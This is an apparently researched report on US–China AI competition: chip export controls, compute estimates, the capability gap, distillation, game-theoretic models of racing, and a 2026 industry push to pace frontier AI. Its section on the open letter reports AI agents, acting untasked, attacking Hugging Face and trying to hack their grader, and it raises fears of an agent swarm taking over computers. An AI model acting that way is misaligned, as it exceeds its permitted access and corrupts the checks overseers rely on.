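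Under these rules, Chinese companies could still rent chips in other countries and use them over the internet. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers such rentals above about 750 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022 now commonly used as a unit of computing power. It also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some American companies, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Companies that were already renting out chips this way have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, which the government will decide case by case (Lin, in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*).

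### How the controls slow China

Satellite images give some of the best evidence of China's chip shortage. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, runs one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it has as much computing power as 81,000 H100s, or 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI measured the cooling equipment visible from space, worked out how much electricity the site could use, and estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* adds that Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much work with the same power.

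Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have, in total, less than 4% of the computing power of those Nvidia sells. The main limit on Huawei's production is the supply of high-bandwidth memory, since the United States restricted exports of it to China in 2024. China is now learning to make this memory itself, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's supply to go from 73 times Huawei's in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. Huawei's chip designs would then become the larger problem, since Epoch AI expects its chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

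Estimates of China's total computing power are much less certain. In April 2026 ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put it at about 2.8 million H100s. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that favours stricter controls, later estimated 4.6 million, rising to 8.8 million in 2027. Smuggled and rented chips are hard to count, which probably explains much of the difference.

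Chinese developers first felt the chip shortage when they tried to serve customers, since running a model takes chips, as training does. A few days after releasing Kimi K2 in July 2025, the Beijing company Moonshot acknowledged online that users were finding the model very slow. DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model to avoid the same problem, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*.

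The November 2026 rule could affect training more. Moonshot released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. People familiar with the company told Reuters that the usual six months between releases could become a year or more if Moonshot loses all access to chips abroad. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027. Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, missed its November date for GLM-5.5, and the new rule could push the release into 2027.

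Moonshot's expected delay is a worst-case forecast from unnamed sources, and it does not apply to China as a whole. IFP's figures allow a rough estimate of the effect on the country overall. IFP calculates that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones, and that this alone should put them about 13 months ahead. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount of time to the lead, each adds a little over three months.

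IFP expects China to have computing power equal to 8.8 million H100s in 2027, including 2.8 million in other countries. Losing everything abroad would leave 6 million, a drop of a little over half a doubling, and China as a whole would fall about two more months behind. Moonshot would lose more time because it rents most of its computing power and prefers to rent it abroad. Companies that own their chips in China would lose less, at least at first.

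### Efficiency and home-made chips

Opponents argue that the controls have made Chinese developers more efficient and created a market for Chinese chips. There is evidence for both claims.

DeepSeek said in January 2025 that it had trained its model for about $6 million, when American companies were spending tens of millions. One of its inventions, multi-head latent attention, reduces the memory a model needs while running, which matters most to a company with few chips. The chip shortage also helps explain why Chinese companies publish their models. If Moonshot cannot serve all its customers, companies abroad with better access to Nvidia's chips can download its model and run it for them.

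But American companies also benefit from efficiency, and they can copy the methods that Chinese companies publish. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who sees little reason to expect companies with fewer chips to find better methods faster, since they need chips to run the experiments. The chip export controls have probably done more to change which problems Chinese engineers work on than to help them solve those problems faster.

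The effect on Chinese chips is clearer. DeepSeek is rewriting its software to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Chinese regulators have told new data centres that receive state money to use only domestic chips, Heffernan reports. Nvidia did not sell even its weaker H20 chips in China in the quarter that ended in July 2025 (Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*). In May 2026, four months after Washington agreed to consider sales of the H200, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had "really largely conceded" the Chinese market, so the change in policy had probably produced few orders.

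China had wanted its own chip industry for years before 2022, and US export controls brought that industry customers. The software for Chinese chips is less stable than Nvidia's and poorly documented, as Epoch AI explains, so a Chinese developer that could buy Nvidia's chips freely would have had little reason to use Huawei's. DeepSeek's engineers are now helping to fix that software. As in solar power, experience should improve the product, though it will take years for this to show in large numbers of chips.

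In the short run, the controls have therefore deprived China of more computing power than Huawei has been able to replace. Their long-run effect depends on how soon Huawei can make good chips in quantity, and Epoch AI's forecasts suggest this will not happen before 2030.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The most useful measure of the gap comes from Epoch AI, which combines many test results into a single scale and calculates how long Chinese models took to reach the same scores as American ones. Since 2023, every model at the top of the scale has been American. Chinese models have reached the same scores an average of seven months later, with lags ranging from four to 14 months.

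Those figures run to December 2025, but later estimates are close to them. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 of June 2026 was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, six months earlier. It put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind and judged that the gap was widening, though an independent index showed it holding steady (The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*). In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute found that Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025 (NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*).

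The measured American lead shifts partly because of when companies release their models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, after several American companies released new models, according to the Associated Press's *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). Comparisons by release date also leave out models that American companies use internally for months before selling them. ChinaTalk would add about two months to the American lead to account for this.

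Other reports give the gap as a percentage and conclude that it has almost disappeared. The AI Index reported a gap of 2.7% in March 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026). That figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. The best American model had a rating of 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,464. Such ratings work like those of chess players, in which only the difference between two scores has a meaning. By the usual formula, a lead of 39 points gives the following chance of winning a comparison:

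1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

People preferred the American model about 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change that rate, but it would reduce the gap between the ratings to 1.6%, so the size of the gap in percent means very little.

Percentage scores on ordinary tests have a different weakness, because the best models' scores bunch together as they approach full marks. In October 2026, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported scores of 81.1 for a DeepSeek model and 83.4 for Anthropic's on one set of tests. Tom's Hardware reports that on a harder set a month later, the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American one 65. A gap measured in months is easier to interpret, and the best estimate is still about seven months.

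### What China gains by following

A 16-fold advantage in computing power should give American developers a 13-month lead, but they lead by only about seven months. Much of the difference comes from the help a follower gets from the leader.

One source of help is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to distillation by Chinese developers, including Moonshot, Z.ai and the internet company Alibaba. China's government rejects such accusations, and Moonshot has said that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from design changes. IFP estimates that distillation shortens the American lead by about six and a half months. Few experiments have measured the effect of distillation, so this estimate could be far off.

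Followers also learn which methods work without repeating the failures, and they can buy specialised training data for much less a few months after American companies have used it. A ChinaTalk article concludes that China would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States at all.

American companies are now trying to make it harder for rivals to follow them by hiding most of their models' reasoning and blocking suspicious accounts. Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers are obtaining 90% to 99% less data. According to Reuters' sources, these defences have slowed Moonshot and Z.ai, although Moonshot has turned to Google's and Meta's models instead. Anthropic expects people to find ways around the defences.

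Zhang Yiming, the founder of the Chinese company ByteDance, has forbidden its AI division to distil other companies' models. He reportedly believes that distillation can keep narrowing the gap with the leading models but makes it hard to overtake them. If he is right, the speed of Chinese AI development depends a good deal on America's, because faster American progress gives Chinese developers more to learn from.

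### Researchers and published work

American universities and companies depend heavily on researchers from China, who made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025. Tensions between the two countries could slow American AI if they drove many of these researchers away. Qian cites a study that followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. By 2025, after six years of worsening relations, 87 were still at American institutions.

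That is strong evidence against a mass departure. Researchers who return to China to work at AI companies earn about an eighth as much and have far fewer chips for experiments. But the study covers only people who already had American jobs in 2019, so it leaves out students who decided not to come or could not get a visa. 80,000 Hours also reports that more of China's top researchers are staying there to work. The separation is therefore likely to appear first among young researchers and to affect American AI only after some years.

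Losing touch with Chinese research would also harm the United States more than it once would have. Business Today reports that the number of Chinese papers among the 100 most-cited AI papers rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024, while the American number fell from 64 to 46. During the First World War, the scientists hurt most by losing contact with foreign research were those who had relied on the very best of it, and American AI researchers now have more such work to lose. The paper counts do not show whether American and Chinese researchers cite each other less than before.

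The two communities are still much more closely connected than the wartime ones were. Chinese developers publish their models and many of their methods, and American companies use them. Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, built its own model on top of a Chinese one. The flow from America to China has narrowed more, mainly because American companies keep their best methods secret from all their competitors, including each other. The American proposal to extend NASA's ban on work with China to all federally funded science would affect university researchers far more than these companies.

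### The effect on each country and on the total

In the United States, rivalry with China has probably sped up AI a little. It has helped companies get permits and electricity and avoid new rules. But commercial investment was growing several-fold a year at companies such as Anthropic, and no government measure comes close to that in scale. Without China, the leading American models would very likely have arrived within a few months of when they did.

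The effect on China is larger, and it both speeds up and slows down Chinese AI. American companies showed Chinese ones what to build, and learning from them has probably saved China about half a year. The controls have cancelled some of that gain. China's leading technology companies invest about an eighth as much as their American counterparts, so they would have less computing power even in an open market. If computing power were proportional to spending, the American advantage would be about 7.5-fold instead of 16-fold. By the same rule of three months per doubling, China would then be three or four months less far behind.

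This estimate of how long the controls delay China is very rough, because the two ratios cover different sets of companies. Chinese companies might also spend more if they could buy better chips, in which case the true delay is longer. The November 2026 rule could add about two more months.

Demand for AI chips exceeds supply, so Nvidia sells the chips that China cannot buy to other customers, often the American companies at the frontier. Export controls therefore move computing power from China to the United States, which is ahead, and this may slightly speed up the development of the most capable models. But the controls also remove some of the competition that would push American companies to move faster.

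Rivalry probably has little overall effect on how fast the frontier advances. It has done more to change how AI spreads, since the chip shortage is one reason Chinese companies give away models that are only months behind the best. It has also led China to build its own chips and software at great expense, which will make its developers less dependent on American policy in the 2030s than they are now.

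## When does racing serve a state? Arguments and models

Whether racing serves a state's interests depends on what the winner gains, what the rival would do if the state didn't race, and how likely the race is to end in disaster. Much of the recent theory concerns superintelligence, which some people expect to be both a decisive weapon and very hard to control.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He argues that the first country to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, that China will not hold back, and that the United States can manage the danger if its lead is large enough.

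The argument for military advantage is that superintelligent systems might do decades of weapons research in a few years. Aschenbrenner compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, when the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. A lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much, and might even let the leading state find and disable a rival's nuclear submarines.

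Aschenbrenner expects China to compete by building power stations faster than the United States and stealing American algorithms. A treaty to prevent this competition "seems fanciful" to him because either side could secretly break it and win within months. Nuclear arms control was more stable, since each superpower kept thousands of warheads and gained little by building a few more.

Aschenbrenner takes the danger seriously. He argues that a country could stop for six months to make its systems safe if it had a two-year lead, but not if its lead were only two months. Once the United States was clearly winning, he proposes, it would offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for limits on the spread of superintelligence.

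This plan fits the current situation poorly. The American lead is about seven months, far short of the two years that would make racing fairly safe. China's leaders also do not seem to be racing to superintelligence, although Aschenbrenner expected them to start only once they saw what was at stake.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

People who think a race is unavoidable usually describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, a game that researchers at the think tank RAND developed in the 1950s. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if both cooperated. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use this game to set out the case for racing, which they then criticise.

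*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race is a trust dilemma, in which a state wants to race only if it expects its rival to race. The table shows illustrative payoffs for one state in each game.

| The state | Its rival | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 10 |
| Races | Holds back | 4 | 2 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 1 |
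| Holds back | Races | 0 | 0 |

An outcome is an equilibrium if neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. The prisoner's dilemma has one equilibrium, in which both sides race. The trust dilemma has that equilibrium and a second one, in which both sides hold back.

Katzke and Futerman reach this conclusion from the assumptions of those who want to race. If superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence, a nuclear-armed rival would have good reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished, and such a large project would be very difficult to hide. The rival would hold off if it did not understand the stakes, but then there would be no need to race it. It would also hold off if it expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

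Katzke and Futerman argue that the dangers of winning an AI race alone make it worth less to a state than mutual restraint. An AI system that could defeat any army would also do the most harm if its makers lost control of it. It would probably have to improve very quickly to outpace every rival system, which would leave little time to develop controls. Even if the controls worked, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming power over their own country.

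In the trust dilemma, suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better if *p* is more than 1/9, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that checks on an agreement need not be perfect. But this threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the state would need to be more than 50% sure that its rival would hold back.

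Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing is rational. Suppose the United States believes it has a 90% chance of controlling superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. A government that considers human extinction and Chinese domination equally bad faces a 10% risk of extinction if it goes ahead and a 20% risk of domination if it holds back, so it goes ahead. It should hold back if that would reduce the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much one country's restraint affects the other.

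### Three objections to racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit, that winning may not bring a decisive advantage, and that states have better options.

AI could cause a catastrophe in several ways, including a takeover by AI, misuse by the people who control it, a war to stop a rival's project, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Technical work to make AI act as its designers intend would directly address only the takeover. The other dangers also call for laws and international agreements, which take time however fast the technology develops.

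Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced models to study, and can use them as assistants, so slower AI development would also slow safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. Safety tests are also of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop when a model fails one. Their answer is strong if researchers mainly lack time, but weaker if researchers can learn little about later models from today's.

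The doubt about a decisive advantage is better supported by evidence. A small lead may not be enough for military dominance, and a large one is hard to keep when rivals can steal a model or train their own on its answers. Chinese developers are already closer behind American ones than one would expect from their computing power. A country might pull far ahead if AI began to improve itself very quickly, but this would also increase the risk that nobody could control the result.

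Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower two payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma: mutual racing falls from 2 to 1, and racing alone from 4 to 3. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But a state still loses nothing by racing, since it gets 3 whether or not it races if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. A state that was at all unsure what its rival would do would therefore still race. The case for restraint depends mostly on the third objection, that states can make cooperation more valuable or make their rivals less likely to race.

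A state can try to discourage a rival by threatening to sabotage any project aimed at superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could gain time but might fail as algorithms improve and developers need fewer large data centres. If cyberattacks stopped working, states could enforce the threat only with missiles. They prefer agreements on safety rules, with ways to check and enforce them.

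They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. Aschenbrenner thinks the United States should plan for a full Chinese effort, so the two sides disagree more about how China will act than about the logic of racing.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a strategy for the United States that depends less on such predictions. The country would prepare to withstand whatever rivals develop instead of trying to win or slow the race.

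### Effort, safety and the number of rivals

Economists have built formal models of technology races since the 1970s (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*). In typical early models, rivalry increases total spending and makes an invention arrive sooner. For example, if a laboratory has a 10% chance of success each year, the average wait is ten years. Adding an identical, independent laboratory cuts the wait to about five years but doubles the annual cost.

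Later models let competitors watch each other's progress. A company that falls too far behind may then give up, which lets the leader slow down. Rivalry therefore speeds up development most when competitors are nearly level.

These economic models left out the danger that an invention might harm everyone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) added it. In the paper's model, each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster. Enmity (*e*) measures how much a team minds losing. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

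If *n* teams compete without knowing any capabilities, even their own, the probability of disaster is:

1 − *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

It is zero if *μ* is larger than *e* × *n*. The table uses this formula and the corresponding ones for better-informed teams, with *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1.

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
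| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, adding teams makes a disaster more likely because each team is less likely to win and so has less reason to make its own product safe. Knowing teams' capabilities also raises the risk, because weak teams cut safety to catch up and strong teams do so when a rival is close behind. Less enmity between teams lowers the risk. With five teams that lack this knowledge, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 60% to 20%.

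There are exceptions. Extra teams reduce the danger if capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win. Telling all teams every team's capability can also be safer than letting each know only its own, if hostility between teams is low and capability matters little.

Racing may sometimes be best even for the group as a whole. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled developers who can work faster by ignoring safety but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. If ignoring safety makes them 1.5 times as fast and the prize is close, the group does best by racing when the risk of a setback is below 33%, and safety rules make everyone worse off. Between 33% and 78%, developers race even though all would be better off being careful, so rules help. Above 78%, developers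 tend to choose safety without rules.

### What rivals know about each other

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. In their version, a state's chance of winning is:

1 / (1 + e^(−*m* × lead))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and the lead is the difference between the two states' scores. *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.1, a state has a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1 and an 88% chance if *m* is 20. Danger usually rises with *m*, because when *m* is high, a small cut in safety greatly improves a state's chance of winning.

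The role of luck in a race also changes how knowledge of rivals' capabilities affects safety. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety sharply. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness about capabilities is safer overall than secrecy unless small leads are very decisive. In their main example, secrecy becomes safer when *m* reaches 6.

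They illustrate the theory with historical cases. One is the race to launch satellites around the time of Sputnik, which they class as dangerous because it was both close and public. Another is the race to build long-range missiles. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about his country's missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only four such missiles, compared with its own 40.

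The theory can explain why a country that thinks it is behind would hurry, but not why the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, since it added most of them after it knew it was ahead. The case also shows a large increase in weapons more clearly than a decline in safety.

A country that is behind does not always take more risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that if rivals are only moderately hostile, the trailing country will not use a risky technology unless it catches up. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager describe a possible bargain in which the leader shares other discoveries and the follower agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. If being first is very valuable, this bargain works only when the gap between them falls within certain sizes.

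### Four strategic worlds

RAND researchers have modelled the race to AGI differently. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) starts from the prisoner's dilemma. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that states might cooperate once the model includes dangers that build up over time.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a single model that can produce either kind of game. Two states each choose to race or to pause, and the outcome depends on four variables:

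- the capability gap, *Δ*, which is how far the leader is ahead
- the winner's advantage, *W*, from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a state gets nothing if its rival wins safely
- the cost of losing control, *C*, where 1 equals the benefit of winning safely
- technological uncertainty, *σ*, which is higher when a lead says less about who will win.

In this model, a pause is completely safe, while a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. No one has measured the real risk. The 15% is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction.

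A state facing a rival that has paused should also pause if:

*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/*σ*)) × *q* − 1

Here *q* is the rival's chance of winning if both pause. A similar formula applies when the rival is racing. With *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.2, the formulas give these results:

| Capability | Cost of losing control | Outcome | Name of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Below 0.76 | Both race | Preemption |
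| Equal | 0.76 to 2.16 | Both race or both pause | Trust |
| Equal | Above 2.16 | Both pause | Safe Harmony |
| Leader has a 73% chance | Below 0.70 | Both race | Preemption |
| Leader has a 73% chance | 0.70 to 1.57 | Leader pauses, follower races | Subversion |
| Leader has a 73% chance | Above 1.57 | Both pause | Safe Harmony |

For equal rivals, mutual pausing becomes possible once the cost reaches 0.76. If the loser kept 30% of the value of winning, this threshold would fall to 0.23, so making defeat less damaging can do a lot to prevent a race. If *σ* fell to 0.1, the threshold would rise to 1.59, because states race more readily when they are confident about who will win.

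The assumed 15% risk matters less than one might expect, because the model also assumes that a state taking a smaller risk gains less speed. With a 5% risk, the threshold would be 1.21. In reality, taking a large risk might save a developer a lot of time or almost none.

A government that expected superintelligence to cause human extinction if it escaped control would presumably put the cost far above 2, and its best choice in the model would then be to pause. Roussel and colleagues think that governments are moving in this direction, citing open letters, polls and the safety institutes that several countries have founded since 2023. Founding an institute shows concern, but it is a far smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be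 made safe.

### When pacing beats racing

In Roussel and colleagues' model, states choose once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh let two competitors change speed at any time and react to each other. These competitors are profit-maximising companies, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

Each company chooses a speed between 0 and 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed, *g*. There is no danger while the more advanced company stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, each year carries a risk of a disaster that ends both companies' profits. Racing means going at full speed, and pacing means advancing together at speed *g*.

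A company's profits grow at a rate *α* as its own capability increases and shrink at a rate *β* as its rival's does. If both advance at full speed, profits therefore grow at *α* − *β* a year. The discount rate, *r*, measures how much less a company values profits that come a year later. If the yearly risk is a constant, *λ*, the two paths are worth:

- both pacing: 1 / (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))
- both racing: 1 / (*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*)

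Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when *λ* is at least (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). For example, if *g* = 0.5, *α* − *β* = 0.10 and *r* = 0.15, the threshold is 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05, or 5% a year. At that risk, both paths are worth 10 times current yearly profits.

| Yearly risk | Both race | Both pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14.3 | 10 |
| 4% | 11.1 | 10 |
| 5% | 10 | 10 |
| 7% | 8.3 | 10 |
| 10% | 6.7 | 10 |

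When the risk of disaster is 4% a year, or about one in three over ten years, the companies still prefer to race because they would lose only their future profits in a disaster. A government that also counted its citizens' lives would want to slow down at a much lower risk.

Racing can continue above the threshold even though both companies would be better off pacing. Suppose *α* is 0.16 and *β* is 0.06. A leader that slows to speed *g* = 0.5 while its rival keeps racing loses (1 − *g*)*α*, or 8 percentage points, of yearly profit growth. When both slow down, each loses only 5 points, because each also benefits from its rival's slower progress. Between 5% and 8%, mutual pacing and mutual racing are both equilibria, as in a trust dilemma. Above 8%, a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival kept racing, so permanent racing by both is no longer an equilibrium.

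Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, companies can advance faster without danger, and the threshold falls from 5% to 2%. The upper limit also falls, from 8% to 3.2%, so permanent racing by both companies stops being an equilibrium at a lower risk. These results assume that the risk is constant. If the risk instead starts at zero and grows steadily as capability moves further ahead of safety, Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research is almost as fast as development.

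Rivalry between states may make the problem worse. If *β* were 0.15 instead of 0.06, a rival's progress would cancel almost all the benefit of a state's own progress, as it might in a contest for military power. Mutual pacing would then beat racing at a risk as low as 0.5% a year, but the race could still continue at any risk up to 8%. States that care mostly about their relative position therefore have the most to gain from an agreement, but they can remain stuck in a race at the same levels of risk as when *β* is 0.06.

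### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

One way to sustain pacing is for each company to threaten to race if the other does. The threat is weaker if a company can hide its progress. Fudenberg and Koh represent this secrecy as a fixed delay between developing an AI model and releasing it. During that time, a company can build a lead that its rival does not see and cannot later close.

With *α* = 0.16 and *β* = 0.06, the formula implies that pacing is an equilibrium only if the delay is no longer than about 1.8 years at a risk of 5.5% a year, or 3.9 years at 6%. Above 8%, it can remain one however long the delay. These figures suggest that hiding a model for a few months would matter mainly when the risk is barely high enough to justify pacing.

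Armstrong and colleagues found that a race becomes more dangerous when teams know how close their rivals are, while Fudenberg and Koh found that secrecy makes it more dangerous. The results differ mainly because of timing. In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety level once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt them to lower it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond to what they see, so a company has less reason to speed up if it expects others to notice. Information is therefore more likely to help if rivals have time to react before one of them wins. Aschenbrenner expects that a lead of a few months could be decisive, which would leave rivals very little time to react.

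### What the models do not measure

Researchers using these models choose values for the probability of a disaster, the speed of safety research and the size of the winner's advantage or, like Roussel and colleagues, take them from opinion surveys. None of the models measures these values. The models can show the conditions under which racing would be sensible, but not whether those conditions hold. They also do not estimate how many years a race would save, because the speed a state gains by taking risks is also an assumption.

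The models also treat each state or company as a single decision-maker with steady aims. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president faces an election every four years and may care more about the near future than the country as a whole does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such impatience makes racing more likely if the danger grows as capability gets further ahead of safety.

The case for racing is therefore strongest when the rival would race regardless, the loser could not later share the prize, and the risk of disaster is fairly low. For superintelligence, there is little public evidence of such a rival and no agreement on the risk. A government unsure about both has good reason to find out what its rival is doing before it starts to race, because starting could lead the rival to race too.

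## The 2026 attempt to slow frontier AI by agreement

In 2026, staff and heads of the leading American AI companies began to ask for slower AI development. They called this pacing, which means developing AI no faster than safety work can keep up. By early December, one company had delayed a training run by at least six weeks. The United States and China had agreed to talk about AI accidents and to keep people involved in military decisions. None of these agreements limited how fast anyone could develop AI.

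### From an open letter to a three-step plan

In July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", arguing that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks (as quoted in Reece, 2026). More than 1,300 people signed it, according to Fist and Khan in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*. The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down automated AI research, but did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, also signed, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

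Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Nobody had told the agents to do this, and they had also tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet.

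The essay proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company would give outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
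3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could check the other's compliance.

Pacing in this sense would not halt training or technical progress. Amodei thought that even one or two extra years before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers spent that time on alignment, which means making AI systems act as their developers intend. He had seen little point in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks. He wrote that studying them for such dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

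### Support from rivals and refusal in Washington

Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed the essay. Altman promised that OpenAI would also let in evaluators. Musk's support was narrower. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. That would slow the adoption of AI but not its development.

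President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that companies should answer for what they build, but that the United States had to stay ahead of China. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium for the same reason and thought the companies could regulate themselves.

On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI in general). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord also encouraged steps similar to embedded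 evaluators, which gave some official support to the first part of Amodei's plan, the part that slows development least.

Some critics who want AI companies to slow down did not want Amodei to decide how. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. This is a good reason to have a government set the pace, but it does not show that the present pace is safe.

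### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in late September. Their three-day summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but it set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "China-US AI Dialogue". China's foreign ministry described the dialogue as covering the technology's risks and benefits, The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports.

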